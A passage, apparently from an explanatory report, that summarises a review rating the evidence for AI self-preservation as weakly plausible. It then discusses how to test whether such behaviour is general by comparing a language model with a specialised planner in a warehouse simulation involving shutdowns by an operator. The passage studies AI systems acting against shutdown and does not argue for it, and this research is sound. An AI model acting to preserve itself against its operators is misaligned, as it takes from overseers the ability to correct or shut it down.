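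Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious flaws, not that self-preservation is unlikely. No study in their review scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. They also suspect that studies with striking results get more notice, which would make even this rating generous.

A proper test of generality would compare a language model with a specialised planner in the same environment, such as a simulation of the warehouse with the error log. Both would need the same goal, the same actions and the same number of days to plan for. Giving them the same model of the world would be difficult. If engineers write the operator and the log into the specialist's model by hand, they have already identified the incentive themselves, and the planner only has to calculate the best plan. If the specialist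 has to learn about operators from experience, it must go through enough shutdowns and be able to keep learning after them. The language model has already learned about operators from its training text, along with many other subjects.
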